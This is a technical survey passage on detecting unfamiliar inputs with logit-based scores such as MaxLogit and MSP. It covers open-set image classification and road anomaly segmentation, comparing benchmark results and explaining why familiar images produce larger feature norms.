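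| Benchmark | MSP, older training | MSP, improved training | MaxLogit, improved training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| Mean | 79.0 | 92.8 | 94.6 |

Training accounts for 13.9 points of the average gain, and changing the score accounts for 1.7. MaxLogit was better on all six benchmarks, with margins ranging from 0.3 points on Tiny ImageNet to 3.5 on CIFAR-10. Vaze and colleagues attribute this advantage to information about the size of the feature vector, which softmax largely removes.

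The older baseline was weak partly because its networks had trained for only 30 epochs. The improved networks trained for 600, with more varied distortions of the training images and a better learning-rate schedule. An experiment on Tiny ImageNet added improvements step by step, starting from a network trained for 100 epochs. Replacing MSP with MaxLogit raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6%. Training for 200 epochs with a smoother learning-rate schedule raised it to 74.8%, and the full recipe raised it to 83.0%. Over the same steps, accuracy on the known classes rose from 64.3% to 84.2%.

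Models that classify known classes more accurately also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. Across several training methods and small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and detection AUROC was 0.95. The relationship was weaker among very different architectures on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.63 for easy unknown classes and 0.88 for hard ones.

Better training also closed the gap between MaxLogit and ARPL+CS, a leading open-set method at the time. ARPL+CS is more elaborate and generates confusing artificial examples during training. When Vaze and colleagues gave it the same improved training, its average was within 0.03 points of MaxLogit's.

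One result from the Tiny ImageNet experiment favours softmax. In the 100-epoch network, switching from MSP to MaxLogit lowered a second measure, the open-set classification rate (OSCR), from 51.4% to 50.7%. OSCR counts a known image as a success only if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly. MSP tends to be low for images the classifier gets wrong, and rejecting those images does not lower OSCR. A system that must both avoid wrong labels and reject unknown objects may therefore do better with MSP, even if MaxLogit separates known from unknown images more cleanly.

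### Distant and similar unknown classes

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* shows the same conflict on a larger scale. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) divided ImageNet into three tests of different difficulty and trained a ResNet-50 for each. The figures below are for ordinary cross-entropy training on the known classes. "Correct" means the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly when the threshold lets through 10% of the unknown images.

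| Known classes | Unknown classes | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit | Correct, MSP | Correct, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Vehicles, food, devices | 88.1% | 96.9% | 55.0% | 65.6% |
| Some hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | 77.3% | 85.2% | 44.0% | 50.1% |
| Mixed | Similar to the known ones | 80.1% | 83.6% | 54.0% | 51.9% |

MaxLogit helps a great deal when the unknown classes are very different from the known ones. In the third test it raises AUROC but lowers the share of correct answers. On another set of held-back classes in that test, also similar to the known classes, AUROC fell from 73.6% to 72.0% and the share of correct answers fell from 43.3% to 35.9%. Bisgin and colleagues advise against AUROC for open-set classification because it ignores whether the accepted images get the right label.

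The rounding problem affected MSP at stricter thresholds. In the third test, so many unknown images had a probability of 1 that no threshold could limit the share of them accepted to 1%. MaxLogit could meet that limit while accepting and correctly classifying 21.1% of the known images. This advantage may matter more than a small difference in AUROC when even a few false acceptances would cause serious problems.

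*Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2025) offers one explanation for the effect of distance, using a theoretical model in which each class has two characteristic features, such as the headlights and wheels of a car. A familiar image contains at least one feature of its class with a strength of 1 or more. An unfamiliar image contains only weak traces of known features, each with a strength of at most 0.4, so the total for any class is at most 0.8. If the network has learned every feature and responds equally to all of them, the largest logit measures this total, and a threshold between 0.8 and 1 separates the two groups.

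A real network may learn only one of a class's two features, since one is often enough to classify most training images. It can then wrongly reject a familiar image that shows only the other feature. Lei and colleagues prove that, in their model, the share of familiar images wrongly rejected is at most about half the share of images that show a single feature.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that unfamiliar images contain only weak traces of known features. That is plausible for a plate of food shown to a dog classifier, but much less plausible for a wolf, which has most of the features of a husky. The third test of Bisgin and colleagues contains many cases like the wolf.

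### Adding other logits

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) tested whether the logits that MaxLogit ignores are useful. They sorted each image's 1,000 ImageNet logits from largest to smallest and used each rank by itself as a score. In Eva, a large image classifier, the 190th and 900th largest logits separated ImageNet photographs from those of unfamiliar plants about as well as the largest did, but the 2nd and 350th hardly did. The useful ranks differed between networks but were similar for different kinds of unfamiliar image.

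Their method, ATLI, adds a selection of these ranks to the largest logit:

ATLI = a_1 + (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} s_i a_i.

Here a_i is the i-th largest logit, minus its average over training images and divided by its standard deviation. M is the set of selected ranks, and |M| is the number of ranks in it, which is 100 in the main experiment. The sign s_i is +1 if the logit at rank i tends to be higher for familiar images and −1 if it tends to be lower.

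Choosing the ranks and signs requires unfamiliar examples, so ATLI creates its own. Half are equal blends of two training images from different classes. The other half are artificial feature vectors drawn from the tails of a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the training features. ATLI keeps the 10% of ranks that best separate these examples from the training images.

Shijo and colleagues compared the scores on six ImageNet networks and six sets of unfamiliar images. FPR95 is again the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

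| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.12% | 58.30% |
| MaxLogit | 81.89% | 54.51% |
| Energy (L) | 80.66% | 56.40% |
| ATLI | 86.86% | 47.78% |

ATLI's FPR95 is 6.73 points below MaxLogit's. The method needs no retraining, and 1,000 training images were enough to set it up with almost no loss in performance. A simpler version that used ranks 10 to 80 for every network reached an FPR95 of 50.20%, but the researchers chose that range after seeing results on real unfamiliar images, which gives it an unfair advantage.

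The table also shows that MaxLogit does not always improve on MSP. MSP had the higher AUROC in five of the six networks. The exception was MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, where MaxLogit reached 83.2% against 77.6% for MSP. However, MaxLogit had the better FPR95 in five of the six, so a paper that reported only one of these measures could favor either score, depending on which measure it chose.

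The signs help explain why the networks differ. Subtracting the other logits worked better than adding them in ResNet-50d, a variant of ResNet-50, but adding them worked better in MobileNetV3. Subtraction corrects for a shift that is higher on unfamiliar images, like the one Liang and colleagues measured in a CIFAR-10 network. If the shift is higher on familiar images, subtracting it loses useful information. The results for the simpler scores fit this explanation, since log MSP subtracts L from the largest logit. By FPR95, MSP was the best of the three simple scores in ResNet-50d, and L was the best in MobileNetV3.

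### Results from 2026

Newer detectors usually beat MaxLogit on large benchmarks, but few are as dependable across architectures. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared 17 scores on five networks, two trained on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet. Mean AUROC was 81.0% for MaxLogit, 79.2% for MSP and 84.9% for the paper's own method, also called CORE. MaxLogit beat MSP on all five networks, by 2.0 to 3.4 points on the three convolutional ones but by only 0.5 and 0.2 on the two transformers, ViT and Swin.

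MaxLogit's lowest result was 77.2%, while some more specialised methods failed when the architecture changed. ASH, which sets the smaller features to zero before computing the logits, reached 83.7% on a ResNet-50 but 36.8% on ViT, well below chance. But MaxLogit still accepted two thirds of the unfamiliar images on average at the usual threshold.

CORE uses the part of the feature vector h that doesn't affect the largest logit. Apart from the class constant, the largest logit depends only on the part of h that lies along the predicted class's weight vector. Yang, Kim and Bahk found that the rest of h tends to point in a characteristic direction for familiar images of each class. CORE measures how closely a new image follows that direction and adds the result to L, after putting both on a common scale. Replacing L with MaxLogit changed the mean AUROC from 84.9% to 84.8%, so MaxLogit works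 almost as well as L in the combined score.

MSP can still outperform MaxLogit, depending on how the network was trained. *MARVEL* (2026) presents a training method for medical image datasets with rare classes and compares several scores on the resulting networks. MSP was better than MaxLogit on all three datasets, with an AUROC of 90.9% against 86.9% on eye images and 91.7% against 84.6% on tissue slides. The method models classes with von Mises–Fisher distributions, which describe the directions of vectors and ignore their lengths, so the size of the logits may carry less useful information.

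The hardest recent test comes from ImageNet's own labelling errors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from the ImageNet validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. The images come from the same collection as the images of known classes, so a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style. They are also unusually difficult because they fooled the people who originally checked the labels.

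Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors, including MaxLogit and KL matching, on eight networks. The best combination of network and detector still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. MaxLogit was not the best detector for any of the eight networks, by either AUROC or FPR95. It also never ranked first in tests of EVA02-L, one of the strongest networks, on 14 other sets of unfamiliar images.

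Variants of the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR95 for six of the eight networks. This distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the class averages, adjusted for the spread of the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried the original version on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but had to give up because of numerical errors. The newer variants first scale every feature vector to the same length, so the methods that perform best on these images discard the feature norm.

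## Scoring pixels: finding unknown objects in segmented scenes

A self-driving car needs to locate unfamiliar objects, but a single score for a whole image does not show where they are. A small crate on the road may also barely change that score, because most of the image is familiar.

Semantic segmentation classifies every pixel in an image. The network outputs one logit per class at each pixel, and the class with the largest logit becomes the pixel's label. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street photographs, has 19 classes, including road, person and train. Dogs are not among them, so a network trained on Cityscapes must give every pixel of a dog one of the 19 labels. Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of objects outside the known classes. MSP and MaxLogit apply directly, since either can be computed at each pixel to give a map in which low values mark possible anomalies.

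In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023) found that a standard network often labels unknown objects on the road as "road" with very high confidence. They attribute this to the large share of road pixels in the training images. This error is especially dangerous for a self-driving car because it marks an obstacle as clear road.

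### StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly

Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets for this task. One of them, StreetHazards, uses the driving simulator CARLA. They placed 3D models in simulated streets and rendered each scene as a whole, so the same light falls on the object and its surroundings. An earlier benchmark, Fishyscapes, pasted cut-out objects into street photographs, and a detector can find such objects by their mismatched lighting. The 250 models in StreetHazards include refrigerators, kangaroos and pirate ships, not always at a realistic size or in a likely place. The network trains on 5,125 images from three simulated towns, with 12 known classes, and the 1,500 test images come from two other towns.

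BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. The researchers chose motorcycles, trains and bicycles as the unknown objects and kept every image containing one out of the training set. The training set has 6,280 images, and the test set has 810 images with the unknown objects.

In this section, FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

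| Dataset | Score | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | MSP | 33.7% | 87.7% | 6.6% |
| | Dropout | 79.4% | 69.9% | 7.5% |
| | MaxLogit | 26.5% | 89.3% | 10.6% |
| BDD-Anomaly | MSP | 24.5% | 87.7% | 3.7% |
| | Dropout | 16.6% | 90.8% | 4.3% |
| | MaxLogit | 14.0% | 92.6% | 5.4% |

The dropout method runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. It came close to MaxLogit on the real photographs but failed on the simulated images. StreetHazards also has a "background" class for everything outside the other classes, but using that class's probability as the anomaly score gave an AUROC of only 58.6%.

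AUPR is low for every method because anomalous pixels are rare. They fill 0.83% of a BDD-Anomaly image on average, and random scores would give an AUPR of about 0.83%. At that rate, a 1280 by 720 image has about 7,600 anomalous pixels and 914,000 familiar ones. A detector with an FPR95 of 14% detects about 7,300 of the anomalous pixels but also flags 128,000 familiar ones, so roughly 19 out of 20 flagged pixels are false positives.

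Real performance may be worse than reported. To save memory, the researchers computed each measure separately for every image and averaged the results. FPR95 therefore uses a different threshold for each image, chosen with knowledge of where the anomaly is, whereas a car would have to use one threshold for all images.

### False alarms at the borders of objects

Many false alarms lie along the outlines of familiar objects, where one label changes to another. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this with both scores, though less with MaxLogit. Suppose a pixel well inside the road has a logit of 10 for road and 2 for sidewalk, with all other classes far lower. Its MSP is 0.9997 and its MaxLogit is 10. A pixel on the road's edge has a logit of 9 for both classes. Its MSP is only 0.5, while its MaxLogit is still 9.

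Hendrycks and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they did not test. In what they call a "hand-off", one class's logit falls as the next one's rises, so the maximum can stay about the same.

Zhang and colleagues report that the maximum logit is often lower at the border of a region than in its middle. One likely cause is that some networks, such as the commonly used DeepLabv3+, compute logits on a coarse grid and fill in the pixels between by linear interpolation. Halfway between a road point with logits (10, 2) and a sidewalk point with logits (2, 10), interpolation gives (6, 6). The MSP is again 0.5, but MaxLogit has fallen from 10 to 6. If unknown objects typically have a MaxLogit of 7, this harmless edge looks more suspicious than they do.

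### Standardizing the largest logit

The typical size of the largest logit also depends on the predicted class. In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) plotted the largest logits by predicted class and found that unknown objects labeled "road" could have higher values than real trains labeled "train". A single threshold for all pixels then either misses the unknown object or flags the train as unknown.

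Their remedy is to compare each pixel with others that have the same label. For each class c, they collect all the training pixels that the network assigns to c and compute the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of their largest logits. A new pixel with predicted class c gets the standardized score

S = (z_max − μ_c) / σ_c.

Suppose the largest logit averages 14 on road pixels, with a standard deviation of 2, and 7 on pole pixels, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A pixel on an ordinary pole has a largest logit of 7.3, and a pixel on a dog, which the network labels "road", has a largest logit of 9. MaxLogit therefore ranks the dog as more familiar than the pole. After standardization, the pole scores (7.3 − 7)/1.5 = 0.2 and the dog scores (9 − 14)/2 = −2.5, so the dog is correctly ranked as less familiar.

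Standardization amounts to using a separate threshold for each class. A threshold of −2 on S accepts road pixels whose largest logit is above 10 and pole pixels whose largest logit is above 4. Computing the statistics requires no labels or unknown objects, and the network needs no retraining.

Jung and colleagues then use neighbouring pixels to correct the scores in two steps. The first step, boundary suppression, marks a zone around every border between two predicted classes and replaces each marked pixel's score with the average score of the unmarked pixels in the 3 × 3 square around it. The method repeats this four times with a narrower zone each time, so the scores from inside the regions spread towards the border. The second step, dilated smoothing, replaces each pixel's score with a weighted average over a 7 × 7 grid of pixels spaced six apart, with the nearest pixels weighted most.

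The table shows the effect on 100 real photographs from Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a part of the benchmark with small obstacles on the road. The network is a DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes.

| Score | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.0% | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| MaxLogit | 92.0% | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Standardized | 96.5% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Standardized, with boundary suppression | 96.8% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
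| Standardized, with both steps | 96.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |

Standardization accounts for nearly all of the fall in FPR95. The two neighbour-based steps mainly improve AUPR, and they depend on standardization. When Jung and colleagues applied them to raw MaxLogit scores, AUPR fell by 1.5 points and FPR95 rose by 2.6. Averaging raw scores across a border between classes mixes scores that have different ranges.

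The false alarms also damage the segmentation, because a wrongly flagged pixel loses its correct label. Jung and colleagues measured this by mean IoU, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the area they cover together, then averages over the classes. Their network scored 80.3% on ordinary Cityscapes images. With a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels in Lost & Found, the score dropped to 19.2% for MSP, 26.2% for MaxLogit and 68.7% for the full standardized method.

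The method adds only about 14 milliseconds to the 61 that the network needs for a large image, but its benefit varies with the test. On Road Anomaly, a set of 60 web photographs showing animals, rocks and other hazards, it improved on MaxLogit by lowering FPR95 from 64.9% to 49.7%, but raised AUPR by only 1.4 points. Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing may erase very small obstacles.

Results from the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark fit this warning. Its anomaly track has unknown objects of all sizes, and its obstacle track has mostly small objects on the road. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUPR of 46.8% for the standardized method on the anomaly track, against 28.0% for MSP, but only 3.4% on the obstacle track, against 15.7% for MSP. Smoothing may be part of the reason, though the paper's table does not separate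 its effect from that of standardization.

Cen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Synergizes with Memory*, object that neither MaxLogit nor its standardized form can distinguish difficult known pixels from unknown objects. A pedestrian in deep shadow may have low logits for every class, as an unknown object such as a dog does, and standardizing against other "person" pixels doesn't make the pedestrian look more familiar. Their method adds a second network trained to reproduce the first network's features on familiar images. The two networks' features tend to differ more on unknown objects than on difficult known ones.

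### The gap between the largest and smallest logit

Zhang and colleagues tried to solve the border problem with another simple score, z_max − z_min. They reasoned that a border pixel may have only a moderate largest logit but still has very low logits for classes that are clearly absent. An unknown object should have fairly low logits for all classes, so its smallest logit should be less extreme.

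For example, an edge pixel with logits of 6 for road, 6 for sidewalk and −8 for sky has the same MaxLogit as a pixel from an unknown object with logits of 6, 1 and −2. The new score, which is the gap between the largest and smallest logits, is 14 for the edge pixel and 8 for the unknown object, so it ranks the edge pixel as more familiar. This gap equals log p_max − log p_min, so it uses only information that softmax keeps.

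Zhang and colleagues tested the gap on networks fine-tuned with pasted-in unknown objects. When a ResNet-101 computed the features, the gap had an FPR95 of 5.7% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, compared with 9.4% for MaxLogit. Its AUPR was slightly lower, at 66.3% against 67.4%. The fine-tuning had lowered the five largest logits on every pasted object, which helps create the pattern the gap detects. The experiment therefore does not show how well the gap works in an ordinary network.

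The same fine-tuning raised MaxLogit's own AUPR from 18.8% to 67.4%, far more than any change of score did.

### Networks that predict masks

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, blame the classification of individual pixels for much of the uncertainty at borders. Many newer segmentation networks work with whole regions instead. The best-known example, Mask2Former, produces a fixed number of region proposals. For each proposal n, it computes class probabilities P_nk and a mask M_n, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the region. The score of class k at a pixel is then

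s_k = Σ_n P_nk · M_n.

The score s_k is a sum of products of probabilities, though papers often call it a logit, and "MaxLogit" in such a network means the largest s_k. The class scores at a pixel need not add up to one, so if no mask covers an unknown object, all of its class scores can be close to zero. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) therefore uses 1 − max_k s_k as the anomaly score. An earlier paper on the same method, *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), reports that applying softmax to the combined scores gave poor results, as it did with the multi-label COCO network.

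Borders can still cause trouble. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that border pixels typically get moderate scores from two classes, while pixels inside a region get a high score from one. Their alternative to the maximum, called "rejected by all" or RbA, adds up the evidence from all classes:

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(s_k),

where tanh is a function that maps positive numbers to values between 0 and 1. Higher RbA values mean less familiar. Take three pixels with two class scores each:

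| Pixel | Class scores | Largest score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the road | 0.98, 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.76 |
| Border of road and sidewalk | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.92 |
| Unknown object | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

The border's largest score is about halfway between those of the road and the unknown object. RbA rates the border as even more familiar than the road. *Maskomaly* (2023) handles borders more directly by finding where the masks of two known classes overlap and giving those pixels a fixed score.

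Nayal and colleagues compared several scores on the same Mask2Former network. PEBAL and DenseHybrid are methods that train on outlier objects.

| Score | Trained on outliers | Road Anomaly AUPR | Road Anomaly FPR95 | Lost & Found AUPR | Lost & Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | no | 77.3% | 16.9% | 58.5% | 22.1% |
| RbA | no | 78.5% | 11.8% | 61.0% | 10.6% |
| PEBAL | yes | 79.0% | 7.2% | 62.7% | 25.6% |
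| DenseHybrid | yes | 78.6% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 21.1% |
| RbA | yes | 85.4% | 6.9% | 70.8% | 6.3% |

Without outlier training, RbA improves on MaxLogit mainly by raising fewer false alarms at the 95% threshold, which fits the border explanation. MaxLogit's AUPR is close to or higher than that of PEBAL and DenseHybrid, except on Lost & Found, where it trails by four points. PEBAL's training lowered the network's mean IoU on Cityscapes from 82.3% to 75.3%.

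MaxLogit's AUPR on Road Anomaly was only 24.4% in the DeepLabv3+ of Jung and colleagues, about a third of its value in Mask2Former. The masks seem to explain only part of the difference, because Nayal and colleagues also used a different backbone, the transformer Swin-B instead of a ResNet-101. When they put a ResNet-101 into Mask2Former, RbA without outlier training had an AUPR of only 38.1%. Its FPR95 was 82.7%, worse than MaxLogit's 64.9% in DeepLabv3+.

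### Road benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, compared eleven methods on driving videos. One was M2F-Video, a version of Mask2Former that processes several frames together. The object F1 score in the table measures how well a method finds whole obstacles without raising false alarms elsewhere, so a large obstacle does not count more than a small one.

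| Method | Lost & Found AUPR | FPR95 | Object F1 | SOS AUPR | FPR95 | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.3 | 56.1 | 35.6 | 72.2 | 20.1 | 25.9 |
| MaxLogit | 10.4 | 36.1 | 44.3 | 74.4 | 21.0 | 31.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 15.0 | 22.8 | 41.3 | 64.8 | 25.1 | 32.0 |
| RbA | 43.0 | 94.4 | 7.5 | 86.2 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| M2F-Video | 60.5 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 57.2 | 15.6 | 21.1 |

MaxLogit has a much lower AUPR than the best methods on Lost & Found but does well at finding whole obstacles. RbA shows the reverse pattern on both datasets. MaxLogit's maps were also unusually steady from frame to frame. On a consistency measure that counts both obstacles and background, it scored 60.2 on SOS, against 13.3 for MSP and 52.4 for Mask2Anomaly.

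The best AUROC on Lost & Found, 98.4%, came from one of the researchers' own models, CC-SAM2. It extends SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, with a decoder that has one output per known class. Its anomaly score is the negative of the largest class output, which is MaxLogit applied to a much stronger network.

On still images, the leading methods combine masks with training on outlier objects. He and colleagues average results over Road Anomaly and the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. The standardized maximum logit has an AUPR of 22.6% and an FPR95 of 49.0%. Mask2Anomaly reaches 87.2% and 9.3%, and their own method, VL-Anomaly, reaches 88.4% and 5.7%. VL-Anomaly uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to help recognise sky and vegetation as normal. These figures compare whole systems, so they do not show how MaxLogit would perform on the stronger networks.

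Tables that collect results from several papers can also contain errors. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists an FPR95 of 10.36% and an AUPR of 40.34% for MSP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which would make MSP much better than the standardized maximum logit. Zhang and colleagues give the same two numbers for softmax entropy, not MSP, with 10.36% as the AUPR and 40.34% as the FPR95. The newer table seems to have both the wrong label and the wrong column order.

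Some recent methods use raw logits in other forms. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) prompts a general-purpose segmenter to find the road and scores each pixel by 1 − σ(z), where z is the pixel's road logit. This ranks pixels exactly as MaxLogit would if road were the only known class. Typical false alarms include road edges, manhole covers and the car's own hood. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2026) train a network so that its positive logits count as evidence for each class. A pixel's uncertainty is K / (K + total evidence), so it depends directly on the size of the logits.

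The standard road benchmarks may make all these detectors look better than they would be in a car. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, point out that the benchmarks count only pixels in the road region and ignore the sky, buildings and vegetation. They tested a small version of PixOOD, the top method on the Lost & Found ranking at the time, which combines each class's logit with the distance to stored examples of that class. Its AUPR fell from 87.5% in the road region to 0.2% over the full image, and its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. Obstacles cover about 0.11% of a Lost & Found image, so an AUPR of 0.2% is little better than chance.

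A system can ignore alarms outside the road, but it then depends on identifying the road correctly. The low AUPRs on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly are measured over whole images, so they are hard to compare with results for the road region alone.

*DriveOSS* extends the task to laser scans, where the network classifies points in space instead of pixels. It has 52 scenes, some recorded at night or in rain or snow, and counts false alarms on all 19 known classes, anywhere in the scene. It also tests the anomaly scores together with the class labels. A point that scores above the anomaly threshold becomes an "outlier", and every other point keeps its predicted class, so false alarms lower the accuracy on known objects.

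## Why familiar inputs produce larger features and logits

MaxLogit works only if unfamiliar inputs tend to get a lower top logit than familiar ones. An ordinary classifier never trains on unfamiliar inputs, so the loss does not enforce this. Researchers have offered several explanations, most of which concern the length of the feature vector h.

### Length and direction

Without the constant b_k, the logit w_k·h equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ_k between them:

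z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k.

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, and ‖h‖ is the feature norm. For the cat photograph in the three-class example, h = (3, 1) has a norm of 3.16. The cat's weight vector, (1.5, 0.5), has a length of 1.58 and points in the same direction as h, so the cosine is 1 and the logit is 1.58 × 3.16 = 5. The dog's weight vector has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.95 with h, which gives a logit of 3.

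The feature norm is the same for every class, so it comes out of the maximum as a common factor:

MaxLogit = ‖h‖ · max_k (‖w_k‖ cos θ_k).

Halving h therefore halves the cat photograph's MaxLogit, from 5 to 2.5. The MSP also falls, from 87.9% to 70.5%. But the MSP hardly changes with the norm of h when two classes are tied for first place. Doubling h might change the logits from (3, 3, −1) to (6, 6, −2), which doubles the MaxLogit but raises the MSP only from 49.5% to 50.0%.

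An unfamiliar input can thus get a low MaxLogit because its feature vector h is short or because h does not line up with any class's weights. There is evidence for both. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that, for most features, the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations are higher on familiar images. Liang and colleagues' averages for their CIFAR-10 network suggest that direction matters too. The nine logits below the top one average about −0.1 for familiar images and 0.8 for unfamiliar images of house numbers. Shortening h moves every logit towards zero, so it cannot easily turn a negative average into a positive one.

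Liang and colleagues model an unfamiliar input's features as a blend of two known classes' features plus noise. Blending changes both the length and the direction of the feature vector. If two classes have typical feature vectors of (5, 0) and (0, 5), an equal blend is (2.5, 2.5), which has a length of 3.54 instead of 5 and a cosine of 0.71 with each original. If each class's weights point the same way as its typical features, the top logit falls by half, because the changes in length and direction each multiply it by about 0.71.

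### How training lengthens the features

Vaze and colleagues trace the difference in length to the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of class y is L − z_y. If h grows by 1%, every logit does too, and the loss changes by about 1% of

Σ_k p_k z_k − z_y,

which is the probability-weighted average of the logits minus the correct logit. For the cat photograph, the weighted average is 4.75. With the label "cat", the difference is 4.75 − 5 = −0.25, so longer features lower the loss. If the label were "dog", it would be 4.75 − 3 = 1.75, and longer features would raise the loss seven times as steeply. The top logit is never below the weighted average, so lengthening h never hurts when the prediction is correct. For misclassified images, shortening h usually helps.

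Vaze and colleagues make this argument in words. They say that training has to lower the logits of the wrong classes for hard examples. A network with only two features can do this only by shortening h, whereas a larger network could also change the direction of h. Their last step is to assume that the network treats images of new classes like hard examples of known ones.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four unknown ones. They left out the constants b_k, so the formula for MaxLogit above holds exactly, and measured the mean feature norm of the test images during training. One network had the usual 128 features. Another had two, which let the researchers plot each image as a point. In both networks, known and unknown images started with similar feature norms, but the norms of the known images then grew much more.

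Vaze and colleagues also plotted the AUROC of MaxLogit, MSP and the feature norm during the training of the 128-feature network. MaxLogit did noticeably better than MSP, and the feature norm alone did remarkably well, although it ignores the class weights. Halving h did change the cat photograph's MSP, so their conclusion that softmax cancels out the feature norm is too strong.

The mean norms also hide differences between classes. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) notes that some known classes in the two-feature plot have shorter features than the unknown images.

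Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the training account does not hold in general. With weight decay, feature norms can fall during training, yet familiar images still end up with longer features than unfamiliar ones. This rules out the simplest version of the account, in which familiar features keep growing. But familiar features can still end up longer, because weight decay shrinks the features of all inputs while the loss counteracts the shrinkage only on the training images and others like them. Dietterich and Guyer reprint a plot of one of Vaze and colleagues' runs with a weight decay of 0.001, ten times their usual setting, in which the known classes still have much longer features.

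### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer assume that each feature detects some pattern, such as fur or a wheel, and is active when that pattern is present. An object of a new class has fewer of the patterns that count towards any known class, so its top logit is lower. Their familiarity hypothesis is that MaxLogit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If the known classes were dogs and cats, a kangaroo would get a low score because it lacks many of their patterns, even if no feature responded to its pouch.

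In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with about 6 for images of the other four classes. Images of the six training classes had more active features at every threshold except the very lowest.

These counts do not show whether the missing features describe the object or its background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, whose images come with outlines of the objects. They kept images with a single object and left out people and chairs. Only 3,794 images remained, so they added 295,434 ImageNet images of matching classes. Eight classes were known: aeroplanes, bicycles, birds, boats, dining tables, dogs, potted plants and trains. Seven were novel: bottles, buses, cars, cats, motorbikes, sofas and TV monitors.

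They then made a copy of each known image in which the object was heavily blurred and the background was untouched. A feature whose activation changes must depend at least partly on the object. The object's outline survives the blurring, so the method can miss features that respond only to the outline. For each feature and class, the researchers averaged the change over the images of that class. If blurring lowered the activation by more than 0.02, they counted the feature as a presence feature for the class. If blurring raised it by more than 0.02, they counted it as an absence feature. Combined with the sign of the class's weight, this gives four types:

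| Type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight | Logit when the object is blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | falls | positive | falls |
| Negative absence | rises | negative | falls |
| Negative presence | falls | negative | rises |
| Positive absence | rises | positive | rises |

The last step was to compare each of the 857 novel images with the average known image of the class the network assigned to it. Feature j contributes w_kj h_j to the logit of class k. If a feature contributes 1.0 on average for trains but 0.2 for a bus labelled "train", it accounts for a 0.8 drop in the logit. Adding up the drops for each type shows where a low score comes from.

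Image 838 had the lowest MaxLogit of all the novel images. Positive presence features lowered its logit by 6.232, which was 83% of the total reduction. Negative absence features lowered it by 1.114, negative presence features by 0.130, and positive absence features by 0.050. Across all 857 images, positive presence features also accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. Some novel images had stronger positive presence features than the average known image, and these were the ones the detector missed.

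The experiment shows that the score drops a great deal when familiar features are missing. It provides less evidence about new features, because the four types leave out every feature that blurring hardly changes. For example, a feature that responds to wings would probably be neutral for boats. If a novel object activated it, a negative weight could lower the boat logit, and the four figures would not include this effect. The detector was also weak on these images, with an AUROC of 67%.

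### Three predictions

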